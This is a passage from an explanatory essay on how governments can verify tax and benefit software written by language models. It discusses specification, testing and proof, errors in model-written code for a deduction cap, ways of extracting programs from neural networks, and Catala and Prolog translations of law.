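# Verifying AI-generated software in critical public systems

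## Learned models, written programs and public decisions

Governments use software to work out taxes, benefits and many other legal rights and duties. For decades, programmers wrote that software by hand from statutes, regulations and official guidance. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large collections of text, can now write much of it. Verification means checking that a program does what it must do. Someone has to decide what verification is enough when an AI system writes a program that determines what millions of people owe.

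A government could also let a language model decide each case directly, without a program. The choice between a program and a model strongly affects what the government can check and when.

### Two designs for a tax office

A tax office with ten million returns to process could use a capable language model in two ways. It could give the model each return, along with the law, and accept the figure that comes back. Or it could give the model the law and the official instructions once and have it write a program. Staff would examine and correct the program before putting it into service, and it would then compute all ten million returns without the model's involvement in any of them.

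A language model is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. The tax program is a *symbolic program*, a set of explicit instructions that a person can read and a machine executes the same way each time. Two taxpayers with the same facts therefore get the same tax, and an official handling an appeal can trace the disputed figure line by line to the instruction that produced it. If a model computed the return, the official has the figure and perhaps an explanation, but the same model generated that explanation, and it may not describe how the figure was computed.

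Programmers separate *build time*, when people make and check a piece of software, from *run time*, when the software handles real cases. An office that has the model write a program uses the model only at build time. Reviewers can then look for the model's mistakes in the code before it is used on anyone's taxes, and one correction applies to every return. But a mistake the reviewers miss affects every taxpayer in the same position. Written programs can do great harm even with no AI in them, as Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed.

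Software for Days' *Software is Mostly All You Need*, an essay by the founder of a start-up that builds systems of this kind, argues bluntly for keeping models at build time. The founder divides office work into judgement and execution. Judgement is sorting that nobody can reduce to written rules, such as telling whether a customer's complaint concerns a refund or a fraud. Execution is applying rules that somebody could write down, such as approving a refund on an unopened item within 30 days. The founder argues that people kept doing execution by hand only because software cost more than it saved. Because AI systems that write code lower that cost, the founder concludes that most uses of a language model belong at build time, and that a model should stay at run time only where a case calls for judgement.

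The essay draws on the founder's own business and has no measurements of its own, but its point about cost fits public software. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) write in *Law and Order* that Direct File, a filing system from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. They also tested the two designs on tax returns. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 66% of returns entirely right when it computed each one itself with web search, while a program that it wrote and repaired got every return in its test right. The percentages suggest that the two sets of returns differed in size.

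### A rule small enough to check by hand

When US taxpayers compute their federal tax, they may subtract from their income the tax they have already paid to state or local governments, up to a limit set by Congress. For 2025 the limit is $40,000, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)* (2025). It falls by 30% of any modified adjusted gross income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Adjusted gross income is a person's taxable receipts less some standard adjustments. The modified figure adds back certain income that the law otherwise excludes, chiefly earnings abroad and income from Puerto Rico and some other US territories.

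With *m* for modified adjusted gross income in dollars, the rule is:

cap = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, *m* − 500,000))

where "max" picks the larger of two numbers. At an income of $550,000 the excess is $50,000, 30% of that is $15,000, and the cap is $25,000. At $600,000 the excess is $100,000 and the reduction $30,000, which brings the cap to exactly $10,000. It stays there for every higher income. The taxpayer deducts the cap or the tax actually paid, whichever is smaller, so a person with an income of $550,000 who paid $18,000 in state tax deducts the whole $18,000.

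The calculation has one more step for married people who file separate returns, and that step must come last. Section 164 of the Internal Revenue Code, as reproduced on congress.wiki, halves their income threshold to $250,000, subtracts the reduction from the full $40,000, and then halves the result. A separate filer with an income of $300,000 has a reduction of $15,000, so the cap is half of $25,000, or $12,500. Halving the $40,000 first would wrongly give $20,000 less $15,000, or $5,000.

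### Specification, testing and proof

A *specification* states precisely what a program must do, but not how. The formula above is a small specification for people who do not file separately. A programmer could satisfy it with a chain of conditions, a lookup table or a single line of arithmetic, and a reviewer would check all three against the same formula.

*Testing* means running the program on chosen cases and judging the outputs. The tester needs a source of correct answers, and the results give direct evidence only about the chosen cases. Suppose a program reduces the cap by 20% of the excess by mistake. It would pass tests at incomes of $400,000 and $700,000, because it gives the right answers there, $40,000 and $10,000. A test at $550,000 would catch the mistake. Choosing cases is much harder for a whole tax return. The 51 returns that Han and colleagues used as their final test for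 2025 exercised about 73% of the program's branches, meaning the alternative routes a calculation can take.

*Proof*, which computer scientists also call formal verification, is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A machine can check the argument step by step. For example, we can prove that the cap always lies between $10,000 and $40,000. The reduction is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the cap above $40,000, and the outer "max" prevents the cap from falling below $10,000. This proof covers every possible income, which no list of test cases could do.

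A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. Han and colleagues sampled 50 computed entries from tax forms. For each entry, they used an AI coding tool either to prove that model-written code matched a reference version or to find an input on which the two disagreed. The tool proved 43 matches and found seven disagreements. The model-written code was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000, where the IRS instructions allow $200,000. The tool found this disagreement, but someone had to read the instructions to learn which version was wrong.

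### Where a public program can go wrong

Several steps separate an act of Congress from the figure on a tax bill. Han and colleagues describe a progressive refinement, in which regulations, guidance, forms and instructions add detail to statutes before anyone turns them into software. They start from the forms because these are closest to code. This makes the translation easier, but the program also inherits any mistakes in the forms or the steps before them. More steps follow after the code is written, when data are entered and an office acts on the result.

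| Link | An error in the case of the deduction cap | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The author works from an outdated or misprinted document | Comparison with the current official text |
| Interpretation | A reader halves the amount for separate filers too early | Legal review, preferably by two people working independently |
| Specification | The precise statement omits excluded foreign earnings | Joint reading by lawyers and programmers, with worked examples |
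| Code | The program subtracts 20% of the excess where the specification has 30% | Testing, or proof against the specification |
| Tools | The compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, has a fault | Tests on the finished program; separately verified tools |
| Data and facts | A record attaches another person's income to the taxpayer | Checks on records; the taxpayer's chance to see and correct them |
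| Institution | The office keeps sending bills after it learns of an error | Audit, appeal, and an official who must answer for the result |

Proving that a program meets its specification checks the code, but not whether the specification follows the law. Testing can also reveal errors in the specification if someone works out the expected answers from the law itself, but testers who take their answers from a faulty specification will reproduce its faults.

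The deduction cap has already led to errors at three of the early links. In the source text, the IRS's *Correction to state and local income tax deduction amount* replaces a passage on the cap in the 2026 version of Form 1040-ES, which people use to pay estimated tax, and adds that the IRS will not revise the form itself. A programmer or language model that works from the form alone therefore starts from the wrong text. The statute's heading above the cap also still refers to the years 2018 through 2025, although amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 164* show that Congress removed the end date from the provision itself in 2025. Anyone who relied on the heading would omit the 2026 cap of $40,400.

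A worksheet is a specification in ordinary language, and the IRS has had to correct one for this deduction. The IRS's *Changes to the State and Local Tax Deduction Worksheet* revises three lines of the worksheet for Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts, and adds one, because of a problem that could affect some filers with incomes above $500,000. It advises those who used the old version to file again if the new one gives them a larger deduction. A company could have proved that its tax software matched the old worksheet exactly, and the software would still have reproduced the worksheet's error.

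The clearest case of misinterpretation is the cap for separate filers. The summary at the front of the IRS instructions gives their halved figures in brackets, $20,000 beside $40,000 and $5,000 beside $10,000, but only the last line of the worksheet shows that the halving comes at the end. Thomson Reuters, which publishes guidance for tax professionals, says the cap reaches its floor at $300,000 for these filers, but under the worksheet it does so at $350,000. The language model's code for this cap, which Han and colleagues print, has the same error. It starts separate filers at $20,000 before subtracting the reduction, so a person with an income of $300,000 gets a cap of $5,000 instead of $12,500.

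The same function uses adjusted gross income where the law requires modified adjusted gross income. The two are equal for most people. A single person with $480,000 of adjusted gross income and $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings should have a cap of $16,000, but the generated code would allow $40,000.

Test returns will expose the halving error only if one of them belongs to a separate filer whose income lies between $250,000 and $350,000 and who paid enough state tax for the cap to matter. A proof would not expose it either if the specification came from the comment the model wrote above the function, since the comment contains the same misreading. The function is only a few lines long, so a patient tax lawyer would find both faults by comparing it with the statute. This is an advantage of having a written program, but only for an office that employs such a lawyer and gives her time to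 read it.

### Why tax and adjudication differ

Most of a tax return is arithmetic on facts that somebody has stated. Of the 1,847 entries in the 26 forms that Han and colleagues examined, 1,021 were raw inputs, such as wages or interest received. Rules determine the rest, in chains of up to 30 steps. An audit may later challenge the inputs, but the program can still be useful if it takes them as given.

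In adjudication, where a court, tribunal or official settles a dispute, the parties usually disagree about the inputs a program would need. A landlord may say that the tenant received notice, for example, while the tenant denies it. Even once the facts are settled, the outcome often depends on an evaluative judgment, such as whether an employer acted reasonably or whether a repayment would cause undue hardship. Legal theorists say such rules have *open texture*, meaning that their text does not settle how their terms apply to new cases. A program can correctly implement the rule "if the employer acted reasonably, dismiss the claim", but someone must still decide whether the employer acted reasonably and enter the answer.

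Courts and tax offices both handle some questions that are arithmetic and others that require judgement. Courts calculate filing deadlines and interest on damages, while tax law can require judgement within a single entry. The IRS instructions let patients count lodging near a hospital as a medical expense up to $50 a night, provided the trip had "no significant element of personal pleasure, recreation, or vacation". Any program can apply the $50 limit. Under the approach in Software for Days, a learned component would decide whether the trip met the other condition and pass the answer to ordinary code. That may be adequate for sorting customer complaints, where a wrong label does little harm and a clerk can change it. But a finding about why somebody travelled for treatment is a legal conclusion that the person may want to contest, and it is not justified by the rest of the program being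 correct.

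## Ways to turn a model's knowledge into a program

A language model can write a tax program because Congress and the IRS have already written down the rules. For much of what AI systems can do, nobody has written down the rules. Neural networks, including those inside language models, store what they have learned as millions or billions of numbers called *weights*, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. If governments want programs instead of models for these tasks, someone must first extract the knowledge from the network.

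In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes that people normally use powerful networks to discover new methods and write them out as software, with a proof that the software meets its specification. People would then run only the software. Tegmark compares this to a scientist who works out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Colleagues would ask for the method as code and check the code, rather than send the scientist up to steer.

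An earlier manifesto, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), makes the technical case. It argues that networks are better than ordinary code at learning, but not at running what they have learned. A small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so a training procedure can calculate which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Written programs can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks them, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. After training, though, a network is only one of many ways to carry out the computation, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when verified code replaces it. Their argument assumes that the network has learned a method that code can express at a manageable length, which is plainly true for a cap on a tax deduction but may not be for recognising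 a face.

### Asking the model to write what it knows

The simplest way is to give the model a description of the task and ask it to write the program. Someone then runs the code on test cases, and the model fixes whatever fails. Han and colleagues made their tax program this way, working from official forms.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for tasks where the models had to devise the method themselves. They were mainly examining other researchers' claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small game-playing network directly, in a single reply. They wanted to know whether a model that failed at this lacked a strategy or only the ability to express it as weights, so they also asked for the strategy in Python, a common programming language. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote a program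 that scored 580 at the arcade game Breakout, while its networks scored about 31. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. Every model they compared did better in Python, though the individual scores are rough because the researchers had three days and ran each request for a program only once.

Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this approach might only start working when it was too late to use it for safety. Humans are the only species that can explain their own skills fairly well, so a network might need roughly human intelligence to do the same. Models can now do it for arcade games and tax forms, but both are easy to state as rules.

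### Searching for a program that fits examples

Programming by example builds a program from inputs paired with their correct outputs. A search procedure generates candidate programs and discards those that give a wrong output. The examples could come from running a trained network on many inputs and recording its answers, and the network doesn't have to explain them.

Many programs can fit the same examples. If the only examples are incomes of $400,000 and $700,000, a search cannot distinguish the correct deduction cap from the faulty version that uses 20% instead of 30%. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge. The usual remedy is to find an input on which the remaining programs disagree, such as an income of $550,000, and ask the user for the right answer. An official who works out the cap from the law then eliminates the 20% program.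 The method makes good use of her time, but if she miscalculates, she eliminates the correct program instead.

### Reading an algorithm out of the weights

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the insides of trained networks to find out how they compute their answers. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) fully automated the conversion of networks into Python code for some very simple tasks. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state, a small set of numbers that carries forward whatever the rest of the calculation needs.

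Their method has four steps:

1. Train the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and give each cluster a label made of bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The formulas for these bits were the rules of column addition: write 1 if an odd number of the three incoming digits are 1, and carry 1 if at least two are. The researchers then proved by machine that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

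The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when given examples and asked to write the program. Thirteen tasks were solved only by extraction, and 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had dropped every task that a network failed to learn perfectly, so the count overstates how often the whole process would succeed. Extraction often failed because the network's hidden states were too noisy to sort into clean clusters, or because the network used a continuous quantity where the method required whole numbers.

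Language models are transformers, and by 2026 researchers could extract programs from small ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They showed that any transformer of a common type has an exact equivalent in this language, provided one normalising step can be treated as linear. The equivalent's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes it useless to a reader, so they removed every part that made no difference to the output and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where they could. They counted the result as faithful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

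This method often produced short, readable programs from networks that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. It failed on networks that could not, and the researchers suspect that those networks contain nothing much like a program. If a tax office runs the program alone, the program has to be right about tax, and agreement with the network is only a means to that. A program that disagreed with the network on one return in ten would be unacceptable as a translation, but the office could still use it if its answers were right.

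So far, researchers have turned only parts of larger models into programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on as it processes each word. They gave a language model a summary of each head's behaviour, had it write Python functions to reproduce that behaviour, and replaced heads with the best functions. The 1,664 programs, covering four models, cost about $150 in total. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three of the models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

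That is a smaller achievement than replacing a quarter of a model with code, because the programs determined only which words the model attended to, and the original weights still determined what it did with them. Some of the heads also did very little. In one model, TinyLlama, switching off the same heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Its experiment replaced attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with programs and trained the altered model until its behaviour on the chosen task matched exactly. Removing the programs then made no difference to the model's decisions on that task, so the match was no evidence that the programs were producing the behaviour.

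Current language models can also read weights themselves. Goworek and colleagues had two of them translate the Breakout network that Astra had written into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But Astra had built that network from an explicit plan, using only 815 of its 20,486 weights, so the translators were recovering a program that was already there. When the researchers trained networks on new games in the ordinary way, Astra could identify where things were on the board but usually failed to work out how the game worked. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player actually had to hit them using a separate action.

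*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods offering mathematical guarantees about what they extract still work only on small models. A government that wanted a program today would do better to ask a language model to write one than to try to extract one from a neural network.

### Keeping a small learned part behind fixed code

Some tasks need a learned component for one step and ordinary code for the rest. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes neurosymbolic programs, in which a pre-trained network turns an input such as a photograph into structured data and explicit instructions process that data. A tax office could use a network to read the figures on a scanned receipt and ordinary code to calculate the tax. A misread figure would make the tax wrong if nobody corrected it, but staff could find the error by checking the figures against the receipt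 before the calculation began.

Conjecture, an AI start-up, wants to build much larger systems on this principle, which it calls *cognitive software*. Engineers would break a job into many small pieces, use ordinary code wherever they can, and confine each call to a language model to a narrow task that they can test separately. But the whole system can be hard to understand even if each piece is readable. Conjecture's own example is Voyager, in which a language model plays Minecraft by writing short functions and reusing them later. Voyager wrote sensible functions for making a chest and mining coal, but it also wrote one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A library of thousands of such functions would be very hard to maintain.

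### How much can a network export?

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with its intelligence. He observes that cats cannot write down anything they know, while people can write down a modest fraction. He expects systems close to superintelligence to be very good at analysing what they know and exporting it.

Testing this requires a way to measure the share. One way would be to fix a set of tasks and score each model twice, once when it handles every case itself and once when a program it has written handles them alone:

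exported share = (program's score − baseline) / (model's own score − baseline)

The baseline is the score that guessing would achieve. The conjecture would gain support if the share rose from one generation of models to the next on tasks that nobody had picked for being easy to program. A share that stayed low on tasks such as recognising images, while models themselves kept getting better at them, would count against it. The share can exceed one, as it did on tax returns, where GPT-6's program did better than GPT-6 did when it computed the returns itself.

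The existing evidence covers only part of such a test. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, mostly could not write good game-playing programs, while models from July 2026 could. This shows that newer models export more, but the researchers did not measure how well the same models play when they choose every move themselves, so the share of their ability that they export is unknown. They also asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules. Astra had to write it in one reply, without using tools or seeing the images. Its networks classified 49.6% of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a network of the same design trained on the data gets 96.7%. Those conditions are harsh, and a model that could see the images and write and debug a Python classifier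 might do much better. The digit result is mild evidence against the conjecture, on the kind of task where the conjecture matters most.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not be enough. If a network's knowledge grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share it can export rises from 20% to 50%, the amount that remains only in its weights grows from 80 units to 500.

### Building a system one reviewed change at a time

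Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, two AI safety researchers, have proposed a procedure called *constructability* for gradually replacing trained networks with code. Engineers start with a simple program that does the task badly. A language model studies the failures and submits a change to the code for approval, as a programmer would. The change goes in only if it passes automatic tests and human review. This procedure would leave a readable history of every decision, whereas ordinary training repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights without leaving an explanation.

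Their best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that used no neural network before 2020. Its developers tested and merged changes in a similar way, and over the years its rating rose by more than 700 points while the code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent wins almost every game.

Gédéon and Segerie also built a small prototype for images. A language model specified how parts combine, such as petals and a central disc forming a flower head, and very small networks learned to detect each part. The assembled system had 76% accuracy in detecting whether a picture showed one type of flower, compared with 92% for a single network trained directly. Because the part detectors were trained, even this result does not come from plain code alone.

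The two authors say they are uncertain about their plan. They describe their reasoning as done from an armchair and expect readers to think that the plan "just won't work". They say the whole idea depends on whether code, or a hybrid of code and small networks, can ever match systems such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, or GPT-2. They noticed that their scheme of image parts grew with every picture they added and could become unmanageable. They are even less confident that the plan would make the world safer, partly because it needs AI companies to refrain from deploying their most powerful networks directly.

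### Tasks with no short program

The main objection to turning a model's knowledge into a program is that some tasks may have no short program, so a faithful translation of the network would be as hard to read as its weights. Recognising dogs may be one such task, since people do it instantly but find it almost impossible to write down how. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, concedes that no theory can predict which tasks ordinary code can handle and which will need a network.

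Computer scientists can state this precisely. The *description length* of a task, which they also call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that performs it. A trained network puts an upper limit on this length, because a program can simply list the weights and add a few lines of code to multiply them together. For a network with *N* weights of *b* bits each,

description length ≤ *N* × *b* + *c*

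where *c* is the size of those few lines. So anyone can turn a network into a program, but the result is worth having only if the true description length is far below the limit. If it is close to the limit, every correct program will be about as long as the list of weights, in whatever language someone writes it.

Most yes-or-no functions have no short program. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every string. Fewer than 2^1000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most about one in 17 million of these assignments has a program that short. The rest need programs of at least 1,000 bits, which is almost as long as the 1,024-bit list of all the answers.

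Networks can learn useful tasks from examples because those tasks are far from random. The tasks can still need a long description, and greater accuracy often requires a longer one. In the experiment with handwritten digits, comparing an image with ten average pictures takes 7,840 stored numbers and gets 82% right, while the trained network takes about 26,000 and gets 96.7%, though neither is necessarily the shortest method for its accuracy. A tax office usually cannot accept the shorter, less accurate version.

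Gédéon and Segerie reply with an estimate. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, they would take 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's desktop operating system. Such a program could exist, but one reviewer reading 1,000 lines a day would need more than 270 years to finish it.

People can check a long program if it divides into parts. Tax law is long, but people can check a tax program because a reviewer can compare one computed entry on a form with its instructions while ignoring most of the others. The weights of an ordinary trained network are not divided this way. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks with long descriptions that nobody can break into separately checkable pieces. Failing to shorten a particular network does not prove the objection for that network, because no general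 procedure can calculate a task's description length. Stockfish showed that very strong chess needed less code than one might have guessed.

### Changing the task

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, grants that deep learning is far ahead on most of the problems that interest people today, but he says people can change the problems. Engineers usually respond to a hard task by training a bigger model, which takes more bits to describe. They could also use what they learn to simplify the model's surroundings, so that the next model needs fewer bits. He calls this *codesign for legibility*.

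Early programs that used websites had to interpret pages designed for people. Many site owners later added separate interfaces that return the same information in a fixed format, so programs using them no longer had to interpret the pages. Chlipala suggests simplifying the environment for self-driving cars in a similar way, by giving them routes more like subway tunnels than unpredictable streets.

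Tax forms are an older case of the same idea. A form asks for a person's wages as one number in one box, so no software has to interpret a year of payslips. Better wording can remove errors too. The cap on the state tax deduction for people who file separately caused trouble because the halving had to come last. The same rule can be written without any halving, with *m* again standing for modified adjusted gross income:

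cap = max(5,000, 20,000 − 0.15 × max(0, *m* − 250,000))

At an income of $300,000, this gives $12,500, the same as the official worksheet. The IRS could print the rule this way without changing anyone's tax, and nobody could then do the steps in the wrong order.

Codesign is less successful where the law depends on a judgement. The form for medical expenses has room for one total, which may include lodging near a hospital. The program is short only because the taxpayer has already made the difficult decision about whether the trip had a significant element of pleasure. Congress could remove the need for that decision by allowing $50 for every night near a hospital where the patient receives treatment, whatever else the trip was for. That rule would be easy to program, but people who combined treatment with a holiday would pay less tax than they do now. Congress is free to make that choice,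 but a programmer who made the same simplification to get cleaner code would be changing the law.

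## Translating tax and benefit law into code with language models

Anyone translating law into code has to preserve every condition and exception. Programmers did this by hand for decades before language models existed. Some of their programs now serve as examples for models to imitate or as answer keys for grading the models' code.

### Legal programs written by hand

In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act, which determines who is a British citizen, into the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts, such as where a person was born, and rules stating that one thing is true if certain others are. To check a statement, such as that the person is a citizen, Prolog works backwards from it through the rules, looking for facts that would prove it.

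One provision of the Act fits this scheme badly. It presumes that an infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom qualifies for citizenship unless someone shows otherwise. New evidence about the parents can therefore overturn the conclusion that the infant is a citizen, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, argue that most statutes work like this, with a general rule first and exceptions later. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *default logic*, and Catala is a programming language built on it. Its designers' main example is section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income. The general limit is $250,000. A later paragraph replaces that figure with $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet certain conditions.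 Slightly simplified, the two paragraphs look like this in Catala:

```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A single person with a $400,000 profit pays tax on $150,000 of it, while a qualifying couple with the same profit pays tax on none of it.

To find the value of a term such as the cap, Catala looks at the exceptions first:

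1. If exactly one exception applies, Catala uses its value.
2. If no exception applies, Catala uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own condition holds.
3. If no exception applies and the general rule's condition fails, the term has no value at that point.
4. If two or more exceptions apply and nothing ranks one above the other, the program stops with an error.

Catala's main safeguard is that a program stops when two conflicting exceptions apply. Suppose Congress added an exception that set the cap at $300,000 for some sellers, and a couple qualified for both that exception and an existing one. In most languages, a programmer would write a chain of conditions, and the program would apply the first one that matched without reporting the conflict. Because a Catala program would stop instead, someone would have to find out whether the programmer or Congress had made the mistake.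 Catala also allows exceptions to exceptions, which its designers found in real statutes.

Because Catala works out the order of calculation itself, programmers can put each piece of code directly below the paragraph of law it translates. The designers intend lawyers to sit beside the programmers and check each piece, and lawyers helped to choose the language's keywords. After a short briefing, 15 French law students read part of the section 121 program and were generally positive about it. They gave mixed answers on whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. The designers think the answers were mixed because the students were unfamiliar with US tax law.

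Working in pairs is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121. The designers estimate that a small team could translate the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years.

### An exception missing from French benefits software

The designers also translated the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The result was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. They ran some test cases through it and through the French government's online benefits simulator, and the answers agreed.

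The simulator had no option for children in the care of social services, so the designers could not compare that case. They instead read the simulator's source code, which was available from OpenFisca, an open-source project for tax and benefit rules. The family benefits code, 365 lines of Python, mistakenly applied the income cap to one-child families in the overseas territories, although French law exempts them. OpenFisca corrected this after Merigoux and colleagues reported it.

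Catala's designers found this bug because they had just written out every exception themselves and could compare their version with somebody else's. Catala's error checks did not find it, since they only work on Catala programs. The test cases had missed it too, presumably because none involved an overseas family with one child. The bug was in software that tells families what benefits to expect, and the designers do not say whether the software that pays the benefits had the same bug.

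### Translating tax cases into Prolog

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models could do this kind of translation. The test used 100 invented tax cases from SARA, a collection of nine sections of the US tax code and questions about what somebody owes. SARA's makers edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated them and the cases into Prolog by hand, so running the Prolog code gives the correct answers.

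The researchers compared three methods. In the first, a model read the law and the case and computed the tax itself. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts of the case, and Prolog computed the tax. If the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. In the third, people had already written the rules in Prolog, and the model translated only the facts, using five similar cases and their translations as examples.

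They also estimated what each system would cost a company that paid for the system's mistakes. If the system overstates a tax bill, the company pays the excess. If it understates the bill by more than $5,000 and by more than 10%, the company pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Each case without an answer costs the company $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.

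| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per filer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 computes the tax | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 computes the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-4.1 computes the tax | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
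| GPT-4.1 writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 writes facts only, and two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |

Writing the whole program raised accuracy for OpenAI's o3 but lowered it for the company's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. It reduced wrong answers for all three, partly because a faulty program often fails to run and so gives no answer. A taxpayer who gets no answer can still go to an accountant.

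A few large errors account for most of the cost in some rows. When GPT-4.1 translated only the facts, its five missing answers added $13.50 to the average cost, so its eight wrong answers must have cost about $23,400 in total. When two attempts had to agree, the five remaining wrong answers cost about $230 in total. Jurayj and colleagues recommend this last system. They give its cost as $49 in the text and $40 in the table, both less than a fifth of $270.

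The cost formula is better suited to a company than to a government. Under the formula, a system that understated every tax bill by $4,000 would cost nothing, even though the treasury would collect $4,000 too little from each taxpayer.

The second method also lacks the main advantage of a written tax program, which is a single set of rules that people can review once for everyone. The model writes the rules again for every case, so it could read a section correctly for one household and incorrectly for the next. The third method keeps one reviewed set of rules and uses the model only to read the facts. It had the best results, but someone had to write the rules by hand, and it had trouble with unfamiliar facts. Every approach failed on two cases in which a person employed overlapping groups of people for different parts of the year.

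### Test cases that models may already have seen

SARA has been public since 2020, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4. Later models may therefore have trained on its cases and answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model that has memorized a case can answer it correctly without being able to apply the law.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) concludes that contamination has substantially inflated reported scores in tax law. In its new tests, models handled changes of wording well but were unreliable when a case was new or combined rules in a new way. Systems that used a model to translate and ordinary code to apply the rules were more robust. This robustness supports the approach of Jurayj and colleagues, but their accuracy figures may be too high because of contamination. SARA's Prolog translations are also public, so contamination could have raised the score of every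 method in the table.

### Translating French law into Catala

In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 pairs of legal texts and expert translations from existing Catala programs. The pairs covered French law on housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. The researchers gave models each provision, along with code that named the relevant concepts and data types, and compared the models' Catala with the experts'.

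GPT-4.1 had probably seen little Catala. Only 2% of the code it wrote was grammatical when it was given no examples, compared with 46% with one example and 89% with 16. The researchers also trained several smaller models on 416 of the pairs. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, wrote grammatical code 93% of the time.

Grammatical code can still compute the wrong amount, and the researchers did not run the programs to check. The few tests that exist for Catala apply to whole programs and cannot check a single provision. The researchers instead measured how closely the models' code resembled the experts' code. The best model scored 61 on CodeBLEU, where identical code scores 100.

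How closely a model's code resembles code written by experts is a poor measure of whether it is correct. In one sample, a model wrote "on or before 30 April" where the experts had "before 1 May", and it lost points although the two mean the same. In another, a model gave the correct sum for a housing benefit, 8,181 euros, but kept it in force until the end of December 2023, while the experts had ended it on 30 September. The two pieces of code look almost identical, but the model's would use an outdated figure for three months.

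Some dates were missing from the provisions. A paragraph that sets an amount often does not state when a later decree will replace that amount, so a model given only the paragraph has to guess the date or leave it out. Several samples contained made-up dates. In the worst sample that Lorenzo and colleagues discuss, a model left out an exception introduced by the French for "except in the case of", added a date condition that the law did not contain, and broke the rules of Catala's grammar. A compiler would catch the grammar errors, but a lawyer would have to catch the other two faults.

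The researchers suggest giving such code to the lawyer and programmer as a first draft, and do not claim that it can be used as it stands. In future work, they want to measure how much time such a draft would save.

### Building a tax program one cell at a time

The tax program by Han and colleagues is the largest of these translations. It covers 26 federal and state forms in more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language in which people can write both programs and machine-checked proofs. They kept the layout of the forms, so each computed entry, or *cell*, has its own small function. They built the program in four steps:

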